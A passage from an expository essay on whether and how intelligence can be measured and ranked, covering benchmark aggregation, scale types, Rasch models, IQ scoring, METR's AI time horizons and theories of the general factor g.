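Zhang and Hardt tested how much these problems affect seven existing benchmarks that average scores and eleven that rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. For each benchmark, they measured diversity, which is how much the order of the models differs between tasks, and sensitivity, which is how much the overall ranking can shift after a change that should be irrelevant.

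For win rates, the irrelevant change was adding weaker models. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, in which two models tie with 10 wins each. A weaker model is then added, which loses to the second model on all nine tasks but to the first on only six. The second model now has the higher win rate, although the order of the original two is the same as before on every task.

For rankings based on averages, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This pulls the models' scores on the task closer together but keeps their order the same, so it has the same effect on the overall ranking as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the mixture of changes that would disturb the ranking most. On GLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks, the worst mixture reversed the order of 11 percent of all pairs of models. On an earlier version of the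 Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks disagree much more, it reversed 54 percent.

The correlation between diversity and this measure of sensitivity was 0.96 across the averaging benchmarks and 0.61 across those that use win rates, where missing results made diversity harder to estimate. The sensitivity measurements are worst cases, found by a deliberate search that could leave as little as 1 percent of a task's answers intact, so they don't show how often rankings change in practice. But they show that a benchmark is more stable when its tasks agree, and that if all its tasks agree, it is in effect a single task.

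Later work by Gordienko and colleagues uses an old result by the economist Duncan Black to look for conditions under which majority comparisons give a consistent ranking. Suppose the models can be arranged in a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks models lower the further they are in either direction from a single best point. With an odd number of measures, majority comparisons then never form a cycle. Using different sets of models and measures on the 57 subjects, they found that majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking in 93.65 percent of cases, compared with 66.64 percent for random rankings. The figure was 100 percent with three measures of accuracy, which is unsurprising because these differ only in how strictly they match the wording of an answer. It was about 81 percent with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

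When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, they suggest a shortlist, the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection used to test machine-learning methods. Forty datasets gave a full ranking, another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist that excluded at least one model.

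The voters can also be people. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) considers LMArena, a site that ranks language models by users' choices between answers. Some users want creativity and others want concise replies, so the top three models might all suit the same group. The paper proposes that any large group with shared tastes should find a model it likes near the top. Such a list is more useful to people who want different things, but it is no longer meant to show which model is best overall.

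### Weights for a purpose

A common reply to the premise about weighting is that a person's purpose gives them a reason to prefer some weights to others. An employer hiring an accountant can weight tasks by how much of the job they take up or how serious mistakes in them would be. These weights are not arbitrary for that employer, even though another employer would choose different ones.

*BankerToolBench* (2026) tests AI agents on investment banking work and weights each part of the work from 1 to 10, based on professional judgement. Under several alternative weightings, including one that stretched the scale to 100, GPT-5.4 always came first and no model moved by more than one place. *StoreBench* (2026), which has agents run an online shop, gives 70 percent of the weight to business results, 20 percent to reliability and the rest to continuity. Doubling the weight on reliability and reducing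 the weight on business results to match moved GPT-5.6 Sol above Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the top four and the bottom model did not move. In both benchmarks, approximately correct weights were enough for most comparisons between models.

Some purposes can also require a different formula. Suppose Task 1 measures a skill that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into computers. A regulator worried about it would look only at Task 1 and put C first, with 95. An employer who needs all three tasks done competently might go by each system's worst score and put C last, with 30. Both would rank A above B, and their different rankings of C don't conflict because they serve different purposes.

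A fixed formula gives a total order, apart from ties, but that order holds only for the purpose the formula was chosen for. If the purpose leaves some doubt about the weights, we get a partial order, which ranks every pair on which all reasonable weightings agree. This partial order usually ranks more pairs than dominance does, because it excludes weightings that nobody with that purpose would accept.

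None of this gives a ranking by intelligence in general. Some researchers try to produce one by weighting every environment a computer could simulate, or by deriving weights statistically from benchmark results, but these methods also involve choices. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe general intelligence as "always relative to the range of goals and environments of interest", which still allows rankings for a particular purpose. Someone who calls a machine smarter than a person without naming a purpose may still be right, if the machine does better for every purpose the listener is likely to have in mind.

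## Whether intelligence is the kind of thing that has a quantity

Adding up points from several tasks makes sense only if the points stand for amounts of something. Some critics say that intelligence does not come in amounts and cannot be measured. Whether they are right depends on what measurement requires, and some uses of numbers require much more than others.

### Kinds of scale

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by what their numbers mean. On a nominal scale, such as bus route numbers, the numbers are only labels. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which applies Stevens's scheme to AI, explains that the other types differ in which changes to the numbers would preserve the information.

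An ordinal scale gives only an order. Runners finish a race first, second and third, but the winner may have led by a second or ten minutes. Relabelling the places 1, 5 and 40 would lose no information.

On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the ratio between the same two temperatures is 1.36.

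A ratio scale has a true zero, at which there is none of the thing being measured. Length, weight and duration have ratio scales, so a plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

Calling one mind smarter than another requires only a partial order. Averaging scores requires an interval scale, and calling one mind "twice as intelligent" as another requires a ratio scale. So a machine could be smarter than people even if intelligence is not a quantity.

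### Michell's objection

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychologists failed to check whether an attribute is a quantity before trying to measure it. An attribute is a quantity if its levels stand in definite ratios to one another, as lengths do. The claim that an attribute is a quantity is an empirical hypothesis, so it could be false. In Michell's view, psychologists saw that test results put people in an order, assumed that a quantity lay behind the order, and began building tests. He partly blames Stevens, whose definition of measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule made testing the hypothesis seem unnecessary.

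The hypothesis is easy to test for length, because two rods laid end to end can match a third. Two people's intelligence can't be combined this way, but in 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey described an indirect test, called conjoint measurement. It needs two factors that jointly affect a result, and it uses only the order of the results. On a mental test, the factors could be a person's ability and the easiness of a puzzle.

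If ability and easiness simply add up, the results must follow certain patterns. For one, people must come in the same order on every puzzle, so if Ann is likelier than Ben to solve one of them, she must be likelier to solve them all. A less obvious pattern, double cancellation, involves three people and three kinds of puzzle. Suppose that Ann does at least as well on medium puzzles as Ben does on easy ones, and Ben does at least as well on hard puzzles as Cat does on medium ones:

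- Ann + medium ≥ Ben + easy
- Ben + hard ≥ Cat + medium

If we add these inequalities and cancel "Ben" and "medium" from both sides, we get Ann + hard ≥ Cat + easy. So Ann must do at least as well on hard puzzles as Cat does on easy ones. If she does worse, no numbers for ability and easiness can be added to give the observed order. Together with some technical conditions, patterns like these guarantee an interval scale for both factors. Michell complains that psychologists have had this test for decades and have rarely run it.

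Some collections of minds would not fit the first pattern. In the earlier example, System C beats A on Task 1 but loses to it on Task 2. Unless those results are flukes, the tasks do not all measure one ability that A and C have in different amounts. Each task could still measure a narrower ability that is a quantity.

### The reply from Rasch models

Defenders of psychometrics reply that they do test the hypothesis, as part of testing their statistical models. Item response theory, a common framework, estimates people's abilities and the difficulties of test items together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, a person of ability a solves an item of difficulty d with probability p, where

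ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The chance of success is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and 73 percent when ability is one unit higher. Because the right side is one number minus another, probabilities that fit the model also show the patterns required for conjoint measurement. Many of Rasch's followers therefore treat a good fit as evidence that ability is a quantity. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh made a broader version of this reply to Michell in 2004, arguing that models that explain answers by an unobserved ability make predictions that can fail, so the assumption of a quantity can be tested.

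However, a good fit supports the model as a whole, and a rival model that only sorts people into a few ordered classes may fit the same answers about as well. Michell also pointed out that, oddly, the information about distances in Rasch's model comes from people's inconsistency. If everyone always solved the items below their level and failed the ones above it, the answers would reveal only an order, so a test with less error would yield a weaker scale.

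Even a perfect fit leaves some choice about the scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that some researchers defend statements such as "twice the odds" as meaningful, while others object that any stretching of the ability scale that keeps the order gives an equally valid model. Rasch's equation gives some support to both views. If A = eᵃ and D = eᵈ, it becomes p / (1 − p) = A / D. The predictions don't change, but doubling a person's A now doubles their odds on every item, which raises a 50 percent chance to 67 percent and a 90 percent chance to 95. "Twice as able" then has a definite meaning. But a scale that used A² would show the same doubling as a fourfold increase in ability, and would predict the same answers.

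According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), scales for cognitive abilities could in principle be built the way temperature scales were, from familiar reference points such as freezing and boiling water. Temperature is an encouraging precedent because scientists used thermometers for more than a century before they had a theory that gave temperature a true zero. There is no comparable theory of intelligence yet.

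*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) includes a preliminary check for a true zero. Its test rates each item by the length of its description under a reference language model. If abilities are on a ratio scale, switching to another reference model should multiply them all by the same factor, as converting kelvin to rankine does. It should not also add a constant, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. The check compares twelve examinees' abilities under different reference models. A high correlation would not be enough, because Celsius and Fahrenheit readings correlate perfectly even though their zeros differ.

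### How an IQ score is made

An IQ score is based only on how someone ranks against others of the same age. A test publisher gives the test to a sample of perhaps a few thousand people and ranks the results within each age group. It then converts each rank to the score at the same position on a bell-shaped normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than half their age group gets 100, and someone who does better than 97.7 percent gets 130. This method produces the bell shape of IQ scores, so the shape is not evidence of how intelligence is distributed.

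An IQ of 140 means that about one person in 260 scores that high, and an IQ of 70 means that about one in 44 scores that low. This doesn't mean that someone who scores 140 is twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70, because the ratio between their scores depends on the scale. With a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 767 and 300.

The original IQ was a ratio. Psychologists divided a child's mental age, the age at which an average child does equally well on the test, by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 140 had a mental age of 14, twice the mental age of 7 of a ten-year-old with an IQ of 70. But this was a ratio of years rather than ability, and it made little sense for adults, whose test results do not keep rising with age.

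Above a certain point, modern scores also stop corresponding to a rank among living people. An IQ of 190 is (190 − 100) / 15 = 6 standard deviations above the mean. On a normal curve, about one person in a billion scores that high, or about eight people alive today. An IQ of 195 would be about one person in the world, and 200 would be one in 76 billion. No publisher can check such figures. The best result in a sample of 2,000 people corresponds to an IQ of about 149, and anything higher comes from extending the curve beyond the data. Bostrom's imaginary machine with an IQ of 6,455 would be more than 420 standard deviations above the mean.

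### "Twice as intelligent"

Suppose developers release one AI system a year, and someone scores the systems in three ways:

| Year | Score | Logarithm of the score (base 2) | Score plus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 101 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 102 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 104 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 108 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 116 |

All three columns put the systems in the same order. In the first, intelligence doubles every year. In the second it rises by the same amount every year, and in the third it rises by only 15 percent in four years. If intelligence has only an ordinal scale, the columns are equally good, and "exponential growth in intelligence" has no definite meaning. If it has an interval scale and the differences in the first column are correct, so are those in the third. In that case the yearly gains double, but it still makes no sense to say that intelligence doubles, because that would require a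 scale with a true zero.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about logarithms in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He adds that researchers seldom agree on which measure of AI capability is the natural one, or on whether a natural measure exists.

### Kelly's missing metric

In 2017 Kelly wrote on The Technium that there was "zero evidence" that intelligence was increasing exponentially by any measure. He thought that only the inputs to AI were growing that fast, and that AI was not becoming twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. The experts he asked agreed that they had no metrics for intelligence.

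Kurzweil told Kelly that adding each level to an AI system's hierarchy takes exponential improvements in computation and complexity, so the number of levels increases linearly. Kelly read this as almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion. But the exponential and linear rates could also describe the same progress on two scales, since the number of levels would be roughly the logarithm of the complexity.

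Without a metric for AI's power, Kelly can no more claim that it isn't doubling than others can claim that it is. But it was reasonable to ask for a metric, and since 2025 there has been one with a true zero, on which AI's score doubles fairly regularly.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Length is the time a human expert needs, so it has a true zero. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which a system is expected to succeed half the time. This differs from how long the system works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

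METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Each AI system attempts each task about six times. METR then fits a curve for each system, in which t is the human time in minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

This is close to Rasch's equation, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If α is 6 and β is 1, the system has a 50 percent chance of success when log₂ t is 6, so its 50 percent horizon is 64 minutes. It has a 73 percent chance on a 32-minute task and a 27 percent chance on a 128-minute one, and its 80 percent horizon is about 25 minutes.

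GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, the longest horizon the tasks could reliably measure.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that systems such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

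The individual values are rough. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide partly because long tasks are scarce and people have rarely been timed doing them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Most human times in the November update are also estimates.

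Ratios between systems depend on the choice of tasks too. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for a version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. (METR corrected an error in its curve fitting that March, so the exact figures have changed.)

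The regular doubling of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizon values. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human task times. Systematic errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

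Kelly asked for evidence of something that doubles at regular intervals, and this is good evidence, at least for tasks a program can check. It measures what the systems accomplish, not just the resources that go into them.

### What a longer horizon means

Doubling a system's horizon still doesn't double its intelligence. The height of a high-jump bar has a true zero, but someone who clears 2.4 metres is not simply twice as athletic as someone who clears 1.2. Many schoolchildren can clear 1.2 metres, while very few people in history have cleared 2.4. Doubling from 60 centimetres to 1.2 metres is far easier than doubling from 1.2 metres to 2.4.

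Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same problem in METR's data. They estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems and compared this with the human times. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

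Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a Rasch ability for each system, which has no natural zero or unit. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons did. METR's chart may in effect have plotted an ability score of the kind Michell questions, labelled in minutes and hours.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared it with a different formula for how success declines as problems get longer. The two ranked the systems in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar length. The paper treats such horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the people and problems chosen, rather than as measurements of an underlying mechanism.

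A task's length also leaves out much of what makes it hard for a machine. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

Outside the benchmark, horizons can be far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

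Some abilities don't yet have a time horizon. For the November update, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5's designs were "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model's were "clearly below the bar". These grades are ordinal, so they show that the designs improved but not how many times better they became.

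An infinite time horizon would not mean infinite intelligence. Ord compares the measure to the average time a machine runs between failures. A system's horizon would become infinite once it succeeded at 100 percent of the benchmark's kinds of task. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

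## What human IQ tests measure and what they leave out

A composite score loses less information when its parts rise and fall together, as the parts of an IQ test do in people. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, even when the tasks are as different as defining words and arranging coloured blocks into a pattern. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, because the correlations between the tests are all positive. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no such tendency.

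Many of these correlations are modest. Those that the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported among schoolchildren in 1904 ran from 0.40, between music and telling pitches apart, to 0.83, between classics and French. In a Scottish sample that took the 11 parts of a standard adult IQ test, they ran from 0.14 to 0.72. The premise that abilities vary separately between minds is therefore only partly true of people. Someone with a large vocabulary is somewhat more likely to have a good memory for digits, but may not have one.

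### How a general factor comes out of the correlations

Researchers summarise the positive manifold with a general factor, or g. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.3. We first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, for a total variance of 4. We then look for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. We require the squares of the weights to add up to 1, because otherwise we could make the variance as large as we liked by using bigger weights.

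The four tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at 1/2 each. Each test also pairs with three others, which gives 12 correlation terms, and the variance of the sum is

(1/2)² × (4 + 12 × 0.3) = 1.9

This sum is the first principal component, and it accounts for 1.9 of the 4 units of variance, or 47.5 percent. If the tests were uncorrelated, no component could account for more than 25 percent.

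On real IQ tests, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in scores, though *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) puts the range at 40 to 60. These shares can make the tests seem more closely related than they are, and they depend on the method. If ten tests all correlated at 0.3, the first principal component would account for 37 percent of the variance. Factor analysis, a related technique that sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test, would attribute 30 percent to the general factor.

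A large first component also doesn't show that one number is enough. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), the psychologist Eric Turkheimer argues that a set of correlations can all be positive and still require any number of dimensions. Suppose two of our four tests are verbal and two are spatial, with correlations of 0.6 within each pair and 0.15 between the pairs. The average correlation is still 0.3, and the first component still carries 1.9 units. But a second component, the contrast between verbal and spatial scores, now carries 1.3 units, so keeping only the first would discard a lot of information. Real tests look more like this. Most current models put g at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability below it and narrower skills below those.

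The positive manifold also appears outside rich countries. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019), Warne and Burningham analysed 97 samples from a total of 52,340 people. A single factor emerged straight away in 71 samples. In 23 of the other 26, several factors emerged, and these had one factor in common. On average, the first factor accounted for 45.9 percent of the variance. According to *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, finding a general factor in many datasets doesn't prove that it is the same factor each time, though that is an obvious explanation.

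The evidence for g may be partly circular. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that psychologists validate new intelligence tests partly by checking that they correlate with existing ones. In one of his simulations, with five made-up tests, dropping the test that fitted worst raised the general factor's share of the variance from 56 to 68 percent. Test designers who discard tests that fit poorly will find a strong g whether or not the mind has one. Warne counters, in comments on the web annotation site Hypothesis, that some of the 97 samples came from researchers who doubt that g exists or matters much. These researchers had reason to include tests that would break the pattern, but with three ambiguous exceptions their data still produced g.

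### Rival explanations of the same correlations

Spearman thought the tests correlate because they share a cause, which he called mental energy. In the example, each score could be 0.55 times a person's g plus something specific to the test. Any two tests would then correlate at 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.3. If he was right, the correlations between tests should vanish among people with the same g. According to Shalizi, this roughly held in Spearman's own data but failed in larger and more varied data sets, which is one reason psychologists added the broad abilities. Researchers have since proposed mental processing speed, working memory and brain size as the common cause, but none is generally accepted.

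Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed during the First World War that mental tests can all correlate with one another without a cause common to all of them. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. For example, if four tests each draw on 100 equally important bonds, each test could share a different 30 with each of the other three and have 10 of its own. Any two tests would then correlate at 30/100, or 0.3, although no bond contributes to all four.

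Shalizi ran a bigger version on a computer, with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 simulated people. One factor accounted for 47.8 percent of the variance, and the data passed a standard check for whether a single factor was enough. That percentage was high by chance, since the average over 1,000 repetitions was 29 percent. Shalizi concedes that the simulated data fit a single factor too well, because real IQ tests fail the same check.

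Critics have other objections to Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, although they presumably sample few processes. Repeating digits forwards and backwards should use mostly the same processes, but scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) are not sure how robust these findings are.

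Han van der Maas and a different group of colleagues had already proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* supposes that abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of memory. The model comes from ecology. In a set of lakes, those with the cleanest water might also have the most fish and plants, without any "lake factor" behind all three, because each promotes the others.

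In their equations, every ability grows until it reaches

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here Kᵢ is the level ability i would have reached alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j raises it. If the four values of K are independent, and each ability adds 11 percent of its own level to each of the others, the four abilities correlate at 0.30. People who end up with high overall scores started with various separate advantages, which then raised their other abilities, rather than with a single advantage they all shared.

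Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory builds on Thomson's, replacing his anonymous bonds with processes that psychologists study, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction. Many kinds of test need these attention processes, while fewer need verbal or spatial ones. Weak attention is also a bottleneck. Suppose someone has a 90 percent chance of meeting a puzzle's spatial demands and a 50 percent chance of meeting its attention demands. They will solve it 45 percent of the time, and even perfect spatial ability would raise that only to 50 percent. Unlike Thomson's theory, process overlap theory accounts for the hierarchy of broad abilities. But Conway and colleagues admit that it has so far not explained how the attention processes themselves work.

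The three versions of the four-test example have the same correlations, so factor analysis gives the same g for all of them. More generally, Van der Maas and colleagues report that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same table of correlations. A factor summarises correlations, and different causes can produce the same correlations.

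Other kinds of evidence might distinguish between the theories. If abilities become correlated because growth in one aids growth in others, as mutualism proposes, the correlations should strengthen during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), by Gilles Gignac, tested this prediction in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor strengthened only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of the rise may have come from differences in the number of tests each age group took. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, but listed important limitations, and van der Maas and Kan later disputed the premise of the test. In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported results more favourable to mutualism after testing 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice. Those who began with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning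 gained more in vocabulary. Several of the explanations could each be partly true.

The correlation between test scores is enough to predict how a person will do on one more test, so its cause hardly matters for that purpose. The cause matters a great deal when extending the prediction to another kind of mind, which may lack it.

### Gould on treating a factor as a thing

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, the best-known critic of g, accused Spearman and his followers of reification, or mistaking an abstraction for an object. SuperSummary's *The Mismeasure Of Man*, a guide to Gould's 1981 book, quotes his view that the first principal component is a "mathematical abstraction" and not a "thing". Gould also pointed out that different sets of factors can account for the same correlations. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone, for instance, rotated the axes of the analysis to pass through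 clusters of similar tests, which replaced g with a set of separate abilities.

Shalizi's factor analysis of car models illustrates Gould's warning. The leading factor rises with price, weight, engine size and horsepower, and falls with fuel economy. It amounts to the car's size, which is a sensible summary of these measurements but doesn't correspond to any single part of the car.

Gould's point about rotation is weaker than it looks, because Thurstone's separate abilities correlate with each other, and a second round of analysis produces g again at a higher level. His point about reification still holds, and much of the later work on mutualism develops it. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) write in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that if mutualism is correct, g is an index with no causal role, and looking for its basis in genes or the brain is useless.

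An index can still measure something. The 2017 paper on network models contrasts a thermometer with an economic index. Temperature causes thermometer readings, whereas the index only sums up what is happening in many separate companies. Economists use such indexes to say that one year was better than another. Gould's objection rules out inferring a single thing in the head from a statistical g, but ranking people doesn't require that inference.

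### Gardner's separate intelligences

Howard Gardner thinks IQ tests leave out whole kinds of intelligence. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), he listed seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, naturalistic intelligence, which covers skills like recognising species. Much of his evidence comes from people with uneven abilities, such as some stroke patients who lose their language but can still compose music, and some prodigies who are exceptional in one field and ordinary in others.

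Cases like these show that a person can be strong in one ability and weak in another. Finding out how closely abilities are usually related takes a sample of ordinary people. In 2006, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon chose two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences, based on his descriptions, and gave all 16 tests to 200 adults. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all correlated substantially with a general factor. The bodily tests and some of the musical and intrapersonal tests correlated with it much more weakly.

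Gardner replied that most of the tests rewarded linguistic and logical skill, whatever they were supposed to measure. That is a fair complaint about a multiple-choice test of understanding people. However, Gardner has not produced a standard set of tests he would accept instead, and without one it is hard to see what could count against his theory.

The results suggest that the more purely mental abilities on Gardner's list are correlated, so an IQ score provides some information about them, but very little about how well someone dances. Whether dancing is part of intelligence depends partly on how the word is defined, but a list of abilities for comparing minds could include it either way.

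### Sternberg's practical and creative abilities

According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025), Robert Sternberg distinguishes analytical intelligence, which mainly concerns solving problems, from creative intelligence for new situations and practical intelligence for dealing with one's environment. He thinks conventional tests cover mostly the analytical kind.

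Sternberg's most striking evidence comes from a village in Kenya, where he and his colleagues tested 85 children on their knowledge of herbal medicines (2001). The children use these remedies on themselves and others, so the knowledge has practical value. Those who knew more tended to do slightly worse on tests of vocabulary and schoolwork, probably because families differed in whether they expected their children to succeed at school or in the village, and the children learned accordingly. An IQ test would miss this skill, but the herbal test may have measured how much time a child had spent learning about herbs rather than a general practical ability.

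Sternberg also led the Rainbow Project (2006), which gave American college students extra tests of creative and practical skill, including writing captions for cartoons. Adding the results to students' school grades and scores on the SAT, a college admission test, improved predictions of their college grades, so conventional tests evidently leave out something that matters at college.

The abilities that IQ tests leave out may not be separate from g. In 2003 Nathan Brody reanalysed data from Sternberg's own test of the three abilities and found that scores for the abilities correlated with each other and with conventional measures of g. A test can improve a prediction and still overlap a good deal with existing tests.

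### Rational thinking

The psychologist Keith Stanovich accepts that IQ tests measure something important. But he argues in *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009) that people with high scores can still think irrationally, because the tests don't assess whether someone weighs evidence fairly or makes choices that suit their own goals. In one well-known task, people choose between treatments for a disease that threatens 600 lives. Some read that a treatment will save 200 of them, and others read that 400 will die. These are the same outcome, so anyone whose choice depends on the wording is making a mistake.

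The correlations with ordinary tests vary a lot by task. Stanovich and Richard West (1998) compared students' SAT scores, which correlate strongly with IQ, with their results on several reasoning problems, such as judging whether a hard-to-believe conclusion follows logically. The correlations were roughly 0.3 to 0.5. In 2008, Stanovich and West reported that some other biases were almost unrelated to SAT scores. When each student saw only one version of the disease problem, the wording influenced students with high scores about as much as students with low scores.

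One reply is that short tasks are noisy. If two abilities truly correlate at 0.6, but one test has a reliability of 0.9 and the other only 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.36. Van der Maas and colleagues warn that tasks designed to compare experimental conditions often lack the reliability needed to compare individuals. This reply works well against the modest correlations of 1998 but less well against the 2008 results, which compare the averages of large groups, where much of the noise cancels out.

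Longer tests of rational thinking correlate more strongly with intelligence. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak combined many such tasks into the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, described in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). Its total score correlates at about 0.7 with a measure of cognitive ability. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues tested 331 people and found a correlation of 0.54 between a rationality factor and a general intelligence factor. By these figures, the two share between 29 and 49 percent of their variance, so an IQ score is a useful but incomplete guide to rational thinking.

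### What IQ predicts at school and at work

IQ scores also predict outcomes outside the testing room, most clearly school results. A meta-analysis by Bettina Roth and colleagues (2015) combined 240 samples with about 105,000 pupils and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between IQ scores and school grades, after correcting for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between a general factor in their test scores at age 11 and a general factor in their exam results at 16.

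Education and IQ scores influence each other. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) found that an additional year of education raises IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points. They drew on studies in which something other than ability, such as a change in the school leaving age, determined how long people stayed in school.

Estimates of the correlation between IQ scores and job performance have fallen sharply. For years the standard estimate was 0.51, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. The table gives that estimate and two later ones. Its last column assumes that both scores and performance follow normal curves.

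| Estimate | Correlation with job performance | Chance that the higher scorer of two people is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 20th-century studies | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 20th-century studies | 0.31 | 60% |
| *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship*, 21st-century studies | 0.22 | 57% |

The first drop comes from a statistical correction. If an employer hires only people with high scores, its staff's scores lie close together and predict performance less well than scores would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the observed correlation upwards. If staff scores are 67 percent as spread out as applicants' scores, the standard formula raises a correlation of 0.25 to 0.36.

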